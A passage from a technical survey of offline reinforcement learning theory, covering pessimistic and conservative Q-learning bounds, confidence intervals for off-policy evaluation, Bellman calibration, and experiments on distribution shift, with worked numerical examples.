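Much sharper results exist for tabular problems. *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies processes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. It assumes that the ratio of the optimal policy's state-action distribution to the data's is at most $C^\star$ at every step. Its first algorithm makes one pass through the data, and each update subtracts a penalty that shrinks with the number of earlier visits to the same state-action pair at that step. The table gives the number of transitions each method needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value, for small enough $\varepsilon$ and ignoring logarithmic factors.

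| Method | Transitions needed |
|---|---|
| Value iteration on the estimated model, with margins | $H^6SC^\star/\varepsilon^2$ |
| One-pass Q-learning with margins | $H^6SC^\star/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Value iteration with margins and variance reduction | $H^4SC^\star/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Q-learning with margins and variance reduction | $H^4SC^\star/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Lower bound for any method | $H^4SC^\star/\varepsilon^2$ |

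For $H=10$, 100 states, $C^\star=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the last two methods need on the order of 500 million transitions, and the first two need on the order of 50 billion. The Q-learning version reaches the optimal rate once $\varepsilon$ is below $1/H$, whereas the earlier analysis of value iteration required $\varepsilon$ below $1/H^{2.5}$.

The number of actions does not appear, because the data only need to contain the optimal ones. The number of states does, and a one-step version shows why. The optimal action in state $s$ has at least about $n\,d^\star(s)/C^\star$ records, where $d^\star(s)$ is the probability of that state. The loss is at most a constant times

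$$\sum_s d^\star(s)\sqrt{\frac{C^\star}{n\,d^\star(s)}}=\sqrt{\frac{C^\star}{n}}\,\sum_s\sqrt{d^\star(s)}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{SC^\star}{n}}.$$

When the evaluator estimates the value of a fixed policy, errors in different states can cancel, and the leading term of the error has no factor of $S$. But if a learner takes a wrong action in one state, errors in other states do not offset the loss.

### Restricting the set of policies

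Instead of lowering values, a learner can restrict the policies it considers. In the 2019 paper, Kumar and colleagues analyse value iteration in which the maximum runs only over policies in a set $\Pi$. Let $\kappa(\Pi)$ be the largest change that this restriction makes to one backup of the optimal Q-function, and let $e(s,a)$ bound the absolute error of every iteration. In the limit of many iterations, the expected loss compared with the optimal policy is at most

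$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C(\Pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^D}\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[e(s,a)]\Big]+\frac{\kappa(\Pi)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The coefficient $C(\Pi)$ measures how much more often any sequence of $k$ policies from the set can reach a state than that state appears in the data, as a weighted average over $k$. Enlarging the set raises $C(\Pi)$ and lowers $\kappa(\Pi)$. The first term again multiplies a shift coefficient by an error. The bound does not limit the size of $e$, an assumed quantity that combines sampling error with the error of the function class and does not involve $n$. The bound also requires the data to cover every policy in the set, whereas pessimism requires coverage of only one.

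The method derived from this bound, BEAR, allows any policy that avoids actions whose probability under the behaviour policy is below a threshold $\tau$. It does not ask the learned policy to match the behaviour policy's probabilities. If the behaviour policy is nearly uniform, matching it would force the learned policy to act at random, however good the data. A second theorem bounds the coefficient for this set by

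$$C(\Pi_\tau)\;\le\;C(\beta)\left(1+\frac{\gamma\,(1-\tau)}{(1-\gamma)\,f(\tau)}\right),$$

where $f(\tau)$ is the data's share of the rarest state that an allowed policy can reach. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\tau=0.1$ and a rarest share of 1%, the bracket is 811. The result establishes that the coefficient is finite but is too loose to help choose a threshold.

In the survival example the behaviour policy takes the target action 10% of the time. A threshold of 0.05 allows the action, and $\kappa$ is 0. A threshold of 0.2 excludes it, so $\kappa=0.81\times(5.26-0.5)=3.86$ and the second term is 38.6, although the actual loss is 4.76. Because $\tau$ applies to a probability, the 0.05 threshold allows the action whether 100 records support it or only one. A support constraint keeps the learner away from actions the behaviour policy never takes, but it does not protect against the error from selecting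 among allowed actions with few records.

### The penalty in conservative Q-learning

CQL adds a penalty to the regression that lowers the values of actions the target policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. At each recorded state, it minimizes

$$\alpha\Big(\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)-\sum_a\hat\beta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\Big)+\frac12\sum_a\hat\beta(a\mid s)\,\big(Q(s,a)-(\hat T^\pi Q_k)(s,a)\big)^2.$$

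Setting the derivative to zero for each action gives the tabular update

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a)=(\hat T^\pi Q_k)(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

The CQL update lowers Q-values for actions that are more frequent under $\pi$ than in the data and raises them for the others, so individual Q-values may still be too high. Averaged over the target policy's actions, the penalty is $\alpha D_{\mathrm{CQL}}(s)$, which is never negative. The CQL paper also proves that the behaviour policy is the only distribution for the raised Q-values that guarantees a nonnegative average penalty for every target policy.

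The estimated value is a lower bound if the penalty exceeds the sampling error at every state. Under the paper's concentration assumption, a sufficient condition is

$$\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{CQL}}(s)\;\ge\;\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}.$$

The required $\alpha$ therefore shrinks as one over the square root of the counts, and with unlimited data any positive value is enough. The right-hand side of the paper's main theorem has $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, where $n(s)$ is the count for the whole state, but in the appendix $\alpha$ is set from the smallest $n(s,a)$. The difference matters for rare actions. In the survival dataset, $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$ is 0.032 and $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ is 0.1.

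The constant matters even more. The assumed bound on the backup error in that dataset was 4.9 and $D_{\mathrm{CQL}}$ is 9, so the condition requires $\alpha\ge0.54$. With 88 returns, the penalized estimate of the target policy's value at this minimum $\alpha$ is $(1-4.9)/0.208$, or about $-19$, even though rewards are never negative. Setting $\alpha=0.03$ would give 3.5 and keep the estimate below the true value of 5.26 in about 98% of datasets.

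The choice of $\alpha$ also changes what the algorithm learns. The CQL paper shows that maximizing the penalized value is the same as maximizing

$$J(\pi,\hat M)-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi_{\hat M}}\big[D_{\mathrm{CQL}}(s)\big],$$

where $\hat M$ is the estimated process and $d^\pi_{\hat M}$ the policy's occupancy in it. With $\alpha=0.54$ the best policy takes the target action about 18% of the time and is worth 0.69, barely more than the behaviour policy's 0.60. With $\alpha=0.03$ it always takes the target action and is worth 5.26. Taking the theory's constant literally would discard nearly all of the possible improvement.

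### The safe-improvement theorem

The paper's last theorem compares the learned policy $\pi^*$ with the empirical behaviour policy in the true process. With high probability, $J(\pi^*)\ge J(\hat\beta)-\zeta$, where

$$\zeta=2\left(\frac{C_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}C_T}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^*}_{\hat M}}\left[\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal A|\,(D_{\mathrm{CQL}}(s)+1)}{n(s)}}\right]-\big(J(\pi^*,\hat M)-J(\hat\beta,\hat M)\big).$$

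The first term is twice the paper's bound on the sampling error in a policy's value. The second is the improvement in the estimated process, which is at least the total penalty, $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ times the average $D_{\mathrm{CQL}}$. For the survival dataset with $\alpha=0.03$, the first term is about 33 and the second is $4.81-0.60=4.2$, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 29, although the learned policy actually gains 4.7. With ten million records in the same proportions, the first term would fall to about 0.36, and the theorem would guarantee a gain of about 4.3.

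The factor of 2 comes from a step that does not hold in general. The proof must bound the sampling error of both policies, and it replaces the behaviour policy's term with the learned policy's because $D_{\mathrm{CQL}}$ is zero for the behaviour policy and nonnegative for the learned policy at every state. But each term averages over the states its own policy visits. Suppose that, from a common starting state, the behaviour policy goes half the time to a state with 500 records and otherwise to one of 500 states with one record each, while the learned policy always goes to the state with 500 records. After the first step, the average of $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$ is 0.52 for the behaviour policy and 0.045 for the learned policy. Keeping both averages in the bound repairs the proof, but the guarantee can be weaker when the behaviour policy visits many different states.

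### What the CQL argument assumes

These theorems depend on the assumption that the data contain every action in every recorded state. If the target policy ever takes an action that was not recorded in a state, the objective includes the linear penalty on that Q-value but no squared error. Lowering the Q-value then always reduces the objective, so there is no minimum. With continuous actions, a state usually appears once with a single action, so the assumption fails in almost every state. In a neural network, shared parameters stop the values from falling without limit, but the tabular theorem doesn't describe how far they fall.

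Xie and colleagues describe CQL's theory as sound in the tabular case but only heuristically extended to function approximation. However, the CQL paper includes theorems for linear function classes and for neural networks trained with one small gradient step per iteration. These theorems require $\alpha$ to be large enough for the penalty to outweigh any overestimation caused by the function class. The learner cannot compute that overestimation without knowing the backups that the class fails to represent.

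The CQL theorems account for selection by assuming a concentration bound that also holds for functions and policies learned from the data. But the learner doesn't know the constant in that bound or, in large problems, the state-action counts. The paper's experiments tune $\alpha$ automatically for continuous control and use fixed values for Atari. Neither choice follows from the theorems, so the resulting estimates need not be lower bounds.

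The penalty depends on action frequencies, but the sampling error depends on counts. If two states have the same frequencies but one has 10 records and the other 10 million, they receive the same penalty, although their sampling errors differ by a factor of 1,000. Because both states share a single $\alpha$, a value large enough for the first is far too large for the second.

Within one state, the penalty for always taking an action with share $p$ is $\alpha(1/p-1)$, while the sampling error grows like $1/\sqrt p$. An $\alpha$ just large enough to cover the sampling error of an action with half the records gives an action with 1% of them a penalty 14 times as large as its sampling error requires. The penalty is zero when the target policy equals $\hat\beta$, so the estimate for that policy still has ordinary sampling error and is too high in about half of all datasets. Therefore, no single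 finite $\alpha$ makes CQL's estimate a lower bound for all policies close to the behaviour policy.

### Later refinements

Jiang and Xie (2025) identify a similar weakness in another common penalty, the logarithm of the ratio between the learned and behaviour policies' action probabilities. Limiting that ratio at each step controls only the product of ratios over a trajectory, which grows exponentially with the horizon. The logarithm also penalises large ratios weakly, since a ratio of a million gives a penalty of only 13.8.

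Pessimistic methods with stronger theoretical guarantees are hard to implement faithfully. Finding the lowest-valued function among those that pass the Bellman-error test is a minimax problem, which is hard to solve reliably with neural networks. Practical versions therefore use ordinary backups, which fix the values of later steps before fitting earlier ones. Pessimism about the starting state then has little influence on the later values, and the guarantee no longer applies. Methods that subtract a margin from each backup are easier to use with neural networks, but the usual margins are heuristics computed from the network's last layer.

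A pessimistic learner can also use different worst-case criteria. Suppose the data place one action's mean reward between 0.4 and 0.6 and another's between 0.2 and 0.8. Maximizing the worst-case reward selects the first action. Minimizing the worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best action, selects a coin toss between the two, which has a worst-case regret of 0.2, compared with 0.4 for either action alone. A third criterion maximizes the worst-case improvement over a reference policy. The learned policy is then never worse than the reference as long as the true process is among the candidate processes. The behaviour policy is a natural reference because its own data cover it.

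*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies pessimism when the reward function is itself estimated from people's choices between pairs of trajectories, so policy selection can exploit errors in the rewards as well as in the transitions. Its analysis uses the Bellman-consistent approach to build a set of plausible policies, and its practical algorithm lowers the discount factor at the state-action pairs where several estimated Q-functions disagree most. With nonnegative rewards, this reduces the estimated value. Lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8 at the survival example's target action would reduce its value from 5.26 to 3.57. The algorithm does this for a fixed percentage of each batch, however small the disagreement, so the effect does not fade as the dataset grows, whereas a confidence margin shrinks.

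## What the dataset can reveal about its own error

The error formulas so far contain unknown quantities, such as the target policy's occupancy and the variance of the next value. The evaluator can estimate some of these from the records. The estimates describe sampling error well at state-action pairs with many records, but they give little information about errors caused by missing pairs or by a function class that cannot represent the backups.

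### Estimating the variance

In the tabular case, every term of the variance formula can be estimated from the dataset. Solving the estimated process gives an estimated occupancy, dividing that by the data shares gives estimated density ratios, and the spread of the recorded next values gives estimated one-step variances. For the survival dataset with 88 returns, the estimated density ratio at the target action is 4.81 and the estimated one-step variance is 1.98. The resulting standard deviation of the estimated value is 0.68, close to the 0.75 obtained from the true quantities. The 95% normal interval, from 3.48 to 6.13, contains the true value of 5.26.

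With exactly 100 uses of the target action, intervals built this way contain the true value in about 94% of datasets. With ten uses, they contain it in only 58%, because having few records makes the estimated error unreliable as well as the estimated value. In 35% of the datasets with ten uses, every use leads back to G, so the estimated value is 10, the estimated variance is 0, and the interval is a single wrong number.

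*Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (Hao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) derived the corresponding formula for FQE with linear functions. The derivation assumes Bellman completeness, independent episodes, and data that vary in every feature direction. FQE's error is then approximately normal in large samples, and no unbiased estimator has a smaller variance. The formula includes covariances between the errors of different backups, because every backup reuses the same records.

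### Resampling the episodes

Hao and colleagues also propose a bootstrap that avoids the formula. From $K$ recorded episodes, the evaluator draws $K$ with replacement, runs FQE on them, and repeats this many times. The distribution of the differences between the new estimates and the original estimate $\hat J(\pi)$ approximates the distribution of the original's error. If $q_p$ is the $p$-quantile of these differences, the 90% interval runs from $\hat J(\pi)-q_{0.95}$ to $\hat J(\pi)-q_{0.05}$. Under the assumptions above, its coverage converges to 90% as the data grow.

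The evaluator has to resample whole episodes, because transitions within an episode depend on one another. In Cliff Walking, a small grid task, resampling episodes closely reproduced the true error distribution, while resampling individual transitions gave an irregular, incorrect one. The 90% intervals from resampling episodes were much narrower than those from importance sampling with a concentration inequality, and their coverage approached 90% as the number of episodes grew. With only ten episodes the intervals were too narrow, and the paper recommends using more than 50.

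The same procedure estimates the correlation between the errors in two policies' estimates, which matters when comparing the policies. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.75 and the correlation is 0.9, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of 0.34. Treating the errors as independent would give 1.06.

A bootstrap measures how much the estimate would vary between datasets, but not how far the estimates lie from the truth on average. In the two-state example where 30% of the data come from state 1, FQE converges to 7.5 although the true value is 1. With a million records, a bootstrap interval would run from about 7.3 to 7.7. A bootstrap also can't measure the error caused by an action missing from the dataset, because that action is missing from every resample.

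### Intervals that hold at any sample size

*Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* (Feng, Tang et al., 2021) constructs confidence intervals with guarantees that hold for finite datasets. The method assumes only that each reward and next state come from the true process, given the current state-action pair and all earlier data. The behaviour policy can be unknown and change over time, and the transitions need not be independent.

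For a candidate $q$, the residual of a record is $q(s,a)$ minus the reward and the discounted next value. At $Q^\pi$ this residual has mean zero given the pair, so its average over the data stays close to zero even after multiplication by a weight function chosen in advance. The method computes the largest weighted average residual over a class of smooth weight functions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this quantity at $Q^\pi$ is at most

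$$\varepsilon_n=\sqrt{\frac{2c\,\log(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ limits the squared residual at $Q^\pi$ times a constant of the weight class. The interval contains the policy values implied by all functions in a class $\mathcal Q$ that pass this test. It covers $J(\pi)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\mathcal Q$ contains $Q^\pi$.

A second form of the interval shows the two sources of error separately. For any weight function $\omega$,

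$$\Big|J(\pi)-\frac1n\sum_i\omega(s_i,a_i)\,r_i\Big|\;\le\;I_{\mathcal Q}(\omega)+\varepsilon_n\|\omega\|,$$

if $\mathcal Q$ contains $-q$ for every $q$ it contains. The term $I_{\mathcal Q}(\omega)$ measures how far the reweighted data still are from the target policy's occupancy, as judged by the functions in $\mathcal Q$. The other term bounds the sampling error and grows with the norm of the weights. The evaluator can compute both. The bound holds for every $\omega$, so an imperfect search for good weights only makes the interval wider.

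In the survival example, a weight of 48.1 on the target action, the estimated density ratio divided by $1-\gamma$, makes the shift term zero and gives the plug-in estimate of 4.81. If the weight class treats each state-action pair separately and the evaluator knows the largest residual at $Q^\pi$, the sampling term is 17.6, which is useless because values lie between 0 and 10. With 100,000 records in the same proportions, the sampling term is 1.8, while the normal approximation gives 0.13. The guarantee is loose here because it allows for the largest residual at all 1,000 original records, although the estimate depends on only 100 of them.

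Feng and colleagues tested 90% intervals on two control tasks and a simulator of diabetes treatment. Their intervals always contained the true value, and their length shrank roughly like $1/\sqrt n$. Intervals from bootstrapped FQE were narrower but missed the true value far more than 10% of the time, and in every trial in one setting. This earlier version of the bootstrap resampled transitions, so the misses could come from the resampling, from bias in the fitted function, or from both.

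The condition that $\mathcal Q$ contains $Q^\pi$ cannot be dropped, because an unrestricted class gives an infinite interval if the policy might start in a state that appears nowhere in the data. An evaluator can reject $\mathcal Q$ when none of its members passes the test, but the data cannot confirm that $\mathcal Q$ contains $Q^\pi$. In the dosing example, no test on the records at doses 1 and 2 would reject the straight line.

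### Density ratios and the effective sample size

An evaluator can also estimate the shift directly. The true density ratio $w$ satisfies, for every function $f$,

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0,\,a\sim\pi}[f(s,a)]=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\Big[w(s,a)\Big(f(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')f(s',a')\Big)\Big].$$

This equation balances visits into each state-action pair against visits out of it. Both sides are averages that the evaluator can estimate without knowing the behaviour policy. Jiang and Xie describe methods that choose $w$ from one class to minimize the largest violation over a second class of test functions. If the second class is too small, a wrong ratio can go undetected.

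A common summary of the weights is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$. It equals $n$ when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single record has nearly all the weight. In the survival dataset it is 100, the number of times the target action was used. It leaves out the outcome variances, so two evaluations with the same effective sample size can have very different errors.

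The effective sample size can also be high when the data lack an action that the policy takes. The earlier policy tries a new action 1% of the time, but every record uses the familiar action. All weights are therefore equal and the effective sample size is $n$, although about half of the policy's value is undetermined. The average weight is a better indicator of this problem, because it falls from 1 to 0.497 if the evaluator counts only the occupancy before the first use of the new action.

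With a linear class, weights can exist even when the density ratio is infinite. Jiang and Xie point out that the weighted data only need to reproduce the target policy's average features. In the dosing example, weights of $-2$ at dose 1 and 4 at dose 2 do this for a policy that always gives dose 3. The weights average 1, and the effective sample size is a tenth of the dataset. With 10,000 records, that is an ample 1,000, but none of the records is from dose 3, and the weights are right only if the reward is linear.

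### One next state per record

Since the error in a policy's value is an average Bellman error, an evaluator might try to measure the Bellman error of a candidate $f$ on the data. Squaring the difference between $f$ and its one-sample target $y_f=r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')f(s',a')$ does not work, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[(f-y_f)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[(f-T^\pi f)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y_f\mid s,a)\big].$$

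Unlike the noise term in ordinary regression, this variance depends on the candidate $f$, so it affects which candidate has the smallest loss. At the survival example's target action, a candidate with value $x$ has an average squared difference of $(0.19x-1)^2+0.0729x^2$. At the true value of 5.26, the first term is 0 and the second is 2.02. The minimum is 0.67, at $x=1.74$. Minimizing this loss with unlimited data would therefore give about a third of the true value, because the variance term is smaller for functions that vary little between possible next states.

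Given two independent next states from the same state-action pair, the product of the two temporal differences is an unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman error. Baird proposed this approach in 1995. A simulator can supply the second next state, and so can a tabular dataset with repeated visits to the pair, but a log in which states rarely recur cannot, a limitation known as the double-sampling problem.

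Jiang and Xie describe a correction due to Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, which estimates the variance and subtracts it:

$$\hat{\mathcal E}(f)=\frac1n\sum_i\big(f(s_i,a_i)-y_{f,i}\big)^2-\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_i\big(g(s_i,a_i)-y_{f,i}\big)^2.$$

The best $g$ approximates $T^\pi f$, so its remaining loss approximates the variance of the Bellman target. Minimizing the expression over $f$ while maximizing it over $g$ makes this a minimax problem. The class $\mathcal G$ has to contain $T^\pi f$ for every candidate $f$. If $\mathcal G$ is the candidate class itself, this requirement is Bellman completeness again.

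When the condition fails, the correction can hide real Bellman errors. In the two-state example that diverged, with evenly split data and zero rewards, the function $(\theta,2\theta)$ has a mean squared Bellman error of $0.34\theta^2$. The process is deterministic, so the uncorrected loss equals this error. The best $g$ in the class still has a loss of $0.324\theta^2$, which the correction subtracts as if it were noise. This leaves an estimate of $0.016\theta^2$, about a twentieth of the true error.

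Averaging Bellman errors without squaring them avoids the problem, because $y_f$ is an unbiased sample of the backup. Errors of opposite sign can then cancel, so Jiang and Xie take the largest weighted average over a class of weight functions. This replaces completeness with the requirements that the value-function class contain $Q^\pi$ and the weight class contain the density ratio, or weights that can substitute for it.

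### Small Bellman errors with large value errors

Even an exact measurement of the Bellman error on the data may not indicate how accurate a value function is. This is because, as the earlier examples showed, value errors of the same sign cancel across the Bellman equation, and infinitely many functions satisfy the equation when state-action pairs are missing from the data. Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that, at $\gamma=0.99$, if the average absolute Bellman error under the target policy's own occupancy is 1, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

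Their 2022 experiments compared FQE with Bellman residual minimization, which trains a network to minimize the Bellman error directly. They used five simulated robot tasks with deterministic dynamics, so the double-sampling problem did not arise. The target policy was a trained expert, and the behaviour policy was a noisier version of it. The table gives results for the Humanoid task, with the value error as a fraction of the average true value.

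| Noise in behaviour policy | Residual minimization: squared Bellman error | Residual minimization: value error | FQE: squared Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 633.68 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

At the highest noise level, FQE's squared Bellman error was nearly 7,000 times that of residual minimization, but its value error was less than a sixth as large. FQE had the lower value error on all 25 datasets with noise. Residual minimization can reduce its loss by changing the value at an unrecorded next action until both sides of the Bellman equation agree. FQE cannot do this because it holds the next values fixed during each regression. It still depends on the network generalizing well to those actions.

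The Bellman error did correlate strongly with the value error on data from the target policy and among functions trained by the same algorithm. FQE's training loss was no better than the Bellman error as a measure of accuracy.

### Choosing among candidate value functions

An evaluator who runs FQE with several network sizes gets several estimates and needs a way to choose between them. The minimax correction requires another function class, whose suitability is just as hard to check.

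Xie and Jiang's BVFT needs no function class beyond the candidate value functions. To compare two candidates, it rounds their values to a grid and groups state-action pairs that have the same rounded values under both. With values between 0 and 10 and a grid of 0.1, there are at most about 10,000 groups, however many states there are. Functions that are constant within each group can represent both candidates up to rounding. Averaging within groups never increases the largest difference between two functions, so a Bellman backup followed by this averaging is still a contraction. If one candidate is $Q^\pi$, it is nearly a fixed point of this combined operation. BVFT handles more than two candidates through a tournament of pairwise comparisons, and its error bound grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

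Suppose the candidates in the two-state example are the true values $(1,0)$ and FQE's answer $(7.5,15)$. The states fall into different groups, so each backup is exact. The true values back up to themselves, while FQE's answer backs up to $(14.5,13.5)$, so the method picks the true values. It would pick a candidate even if all of them were wrong. It also needs data that cover the policy in the grouped process, where transitions are averages over each group. This condition is harder to interpret than ordinary coverage, and it depends on which two candidates are being compared.

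### Calibrating a value estimate

A weaker goal is to check whether the predictions are right on average among states that receive the same prediction. A value function $v$ is Bellman calibrated, in the definition of van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, if

$$v(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r+\gamma v(s')\;\big|\;v(s)\big].$$

If the predictions are the true values, the average Bellman target over states with the same prediction equals that prediction. This average depends on a single number, the prediction, so an evaluator can estimate it without a function class that represents backups over all states. The data contain the behaviour policy's actions, so van der Laan and Kallus build each target from a model of the backup plus a correction weighted by the ratio of the target policy's action probability to the behaviour policy's.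 The average target is right if either the model or the ratio is right.

Their estimate of the squared calibration error also avoids double sampling. For each record, it fits a regression of targets on predictions to the other records. It then multiplies the difference between the record's target and its prediction by the difference between the regression's estimate of the target and that same prediction. The noise in the two factors is independent because the regression is fitted without that record. The second sample therefore comes from other states with similar predictions instead of from the same state.

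Their procedure recalibrates an existing predictor by repeatedly regressing the targets on the original prediction. Its guarantees on the calibration error require neither completeness nor realizability. In the two-state example, putting the predictions 7.5 and 15 in separate bins recovers the true values 1 and 0 from unlimited data. Another version uses isotonic regression, which prevents the corrected value from decreasing as the original prediction increases. Because the original predictions rank the two states in the wrong order, this version gives both a value of 3.

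Calibration cannot detect differences between states that share a prediction. Suppose two states appear equally often in the data, one giving reward 0 forever and the other reward 1 forever, with $\gamma=0.9$. Their true values are 0 and 10. A predictor that assigns 5 to both is perfectly calibrated, because the average target is $0.5+0.9\times5=5$, but it is wrong by 5 in each state. In the paper's bound on the value error, this error is a separate refinement term, defined as the error of the best predictor that uses only the original prediction. That term depends on the true value function, so the calibration error gives no information about it.

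*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (Morimura, 2026) reduces the refinement term with a small sample collected by running the target policy. The method fits a model of the predictor's one-step errors, $r+\gamma v(s')-v(s)$, to this sample. It then groups states by predicted error instead of predicted value and uses the larger offline dataset to estimate a correction for each group. In the example, the one-step errors of $-0.5$ and $+0.5$ separate the two states, and the corrections of $-5$ and $+5$ restore the true values.

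One-step errors do not always separate states this well, because a state's value error also depends on the errors at later states. Morimura shows that part of the bound remains even with a perfect model of the one-step errors, unless the groups also predict which groups come next. Fitting the model to complete returns avoids this but requires complete episodes. In tests on a synthetic process, a customer-management simulator and three robot-control datasets, the method improved on the original predictor in every environment, including those where ordinary Bellman calibration made it worse. The improvement depends on some data from the target policy, which a purely offline evaluator does not have.

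## Experiments that vary the amount of data and the shift

More data should reduce sampling error, even under heavy shift, but not the errors caused by actions the behaviour policy never takes or by a restricted function class. Researchers can separate the two kinds of error by adding records from the same behaviour policy, or by changing the mixture of policies in the data while keeping the target policy fixed. Few published experiments do either without changing something else as well.

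Most of these experiments also use simulated robots or Atari games. Voloshin, Le and colleagues point out in their 2021 benchmark, *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, that these tasks are largely deterministic. In a deterministic task, a single record gives the exact backup at its state-action pair, so extra records help mainly by filling the gaps between recorded pairs and hardly at all by averaging out noise. Results from these tasks are therefore much more relevant to coverage and function approximation than to the variance formulas.

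### Early failures with plenty of data

In the 2019 paper that introduced extrapolation error, Fujimoto and colleagues trained agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, without letting them act. They used DDPG, which trains a value network and a policy network together. One dataset held all the experience from a million steps by an earlier DDPG agent, with a lot of random noise added to its actions. Another held a million transitions from a trained expert. In the "concurrent" setting, a second agent learned alongside the one collecting the data, from exactly the same data.

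The offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data in all three settings, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. In the concurrent setting, the gap appeared in every trial, while the collecting agent's value estimates stayed stable. The amount of data can't explain that gap, because both agents had the same records. But the records contained the collecting agent's actions, so that agent could test the actions it overrated and the offline agent could not.

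In the 2019 paper that introduced BEAR, Kumar and colleagues trained SAC, another algorithm with separate value and policy networks, on increasing amounts of expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The agent's returns stayed negative while its Q-values were large and positive, and adding samples did not close the gap. The decomposition predicts this result when data are missing for a structural reason. An expert takes much the same action each time it reaches a state, so additional expert samples add few new actions.

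Both experiments trained a policy as well as evaluating it, so neither isolates evaluation error. The policy kept moving toward actions whose values the network overestimated, which combines the effect of distribution shift with that of selecting overestimated actions. The experiments are good evidence that the whole training loop can fail however large the dataset is, but a fixed policy evaluated on the same data might have had a much smaller error.

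Results on Atari soon seemed to point the other way. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) contrasts its experiment with one by Agarwal and colleagues, in which standard algorithms trained on the entire 50-million-step history of a learning agent performed nearly as well as an agent that learned online. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues instead collected 10 million transitions with one partly trained policy, which acted at random 20% of the time in most episodes and almost never in the rest. Many of the algorithms then did worse than that policy.

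The two datasets differ by a factor of five in size, but also in diversity, since a learning agent's history contains the actions of many different policies. The comparison can't separate the effects of size and diversity. Some actions in the smaller dataset were chosen at random, so every action had some probability of being taken. But Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, so a network had to infer the values of nearly all the actions not taken on a given screen.

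### Separating shift from repeated use of the data

In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) tried to separate shift from selection. They trained policies on a HalfCheetah dataset from a half-trained agent, using an algorithm that alternates between estimating values and improving the policy. A penalty limited how far each policy could diverge from the behaviour policy. They saved 90 policies from different training stages, penalty weights and random seeds, then trained a Q-function from scratch for each one on held-out data from the same behaviour policy. The saved policy had not been optimized on the held-out data, so chance errors in that data could not have influenced it.

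The squared error of the independently trained Q-functions tended to be larger for policies further from the behaviour policy, and it generally grew during training. Shift therefore caused error even without reuse of the data. However, these Q-functions did not show the overestimation seen in the Q-functions from training. Both kinds were subject to the same shift, so most of the overestimation must have come from optimizing a policy repeatedly against one dataset.

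Their explanation treats the error of each backup, $\varepsilon(s,a)$, as an extra reward, so the estimated Q-function is exactly the Q-function of a process whose reward is $r+\varepsilon$. Improving the policy against this estimate favors large positive errors as much as large true rewards, and each round can move the policy further toward the errors. The argument assumes that $\varepsilon$ stays the same as the policy changes, which is plausible when every round uses the same records and starts from the previous network.

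A small grid example uses no function approximation. One state always gives a reward of 1, and many others give random rewards with mean $-0.5$ and standard deviation 1. The dataset has 100 trajectories of 100 steps. A bad state visited once has a 7% chance of showing a reward above 1, which makes it look better than the good state. With four visits, the chance that its average reward exceeds 1 falls to about 0.1%. All the error here is sampling error, and the learner magnifies it by seeking out states whose rewards are overestimated. One round of policy improvement often did better than several.

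The benchmark experiments vary the behaviour data instead. The table gives normalized returns for a learner that makes one policy improvement step using the behaviour policy's Q-function, which requires no off-policy evaluation, and for its iterative version.

| Dataset | One improvement | Iterative |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, half-trained policy | 55.6 | 47.4 |
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 83.3 | 54.2 |
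| Walker2d, half-trained policy | 85.6 | 75.4 |
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Hopper, random policy | 7.8 | 9.7 |
| Walker2d, random policy | 6.1 | 5.1 |

With random data, which cover more actions, the iterative method did better on two of the three robots. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed the two HalfCheetah datasets, the single improvement did better than the iterative method even when only a small share of the data came from the half-trained policy.

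The re-estimation study used whatever distribution shift arose during training and did not vary the number of records, so it doesn't show how quickly the squared error would fall with more records. It also measured error at state-action pairs drawn from the behaviour policy's data. Errors at actions that only the new policy takes affect this measurement only through the backups that use them, and they could be larger.

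### Fixed policies with other policies' data added

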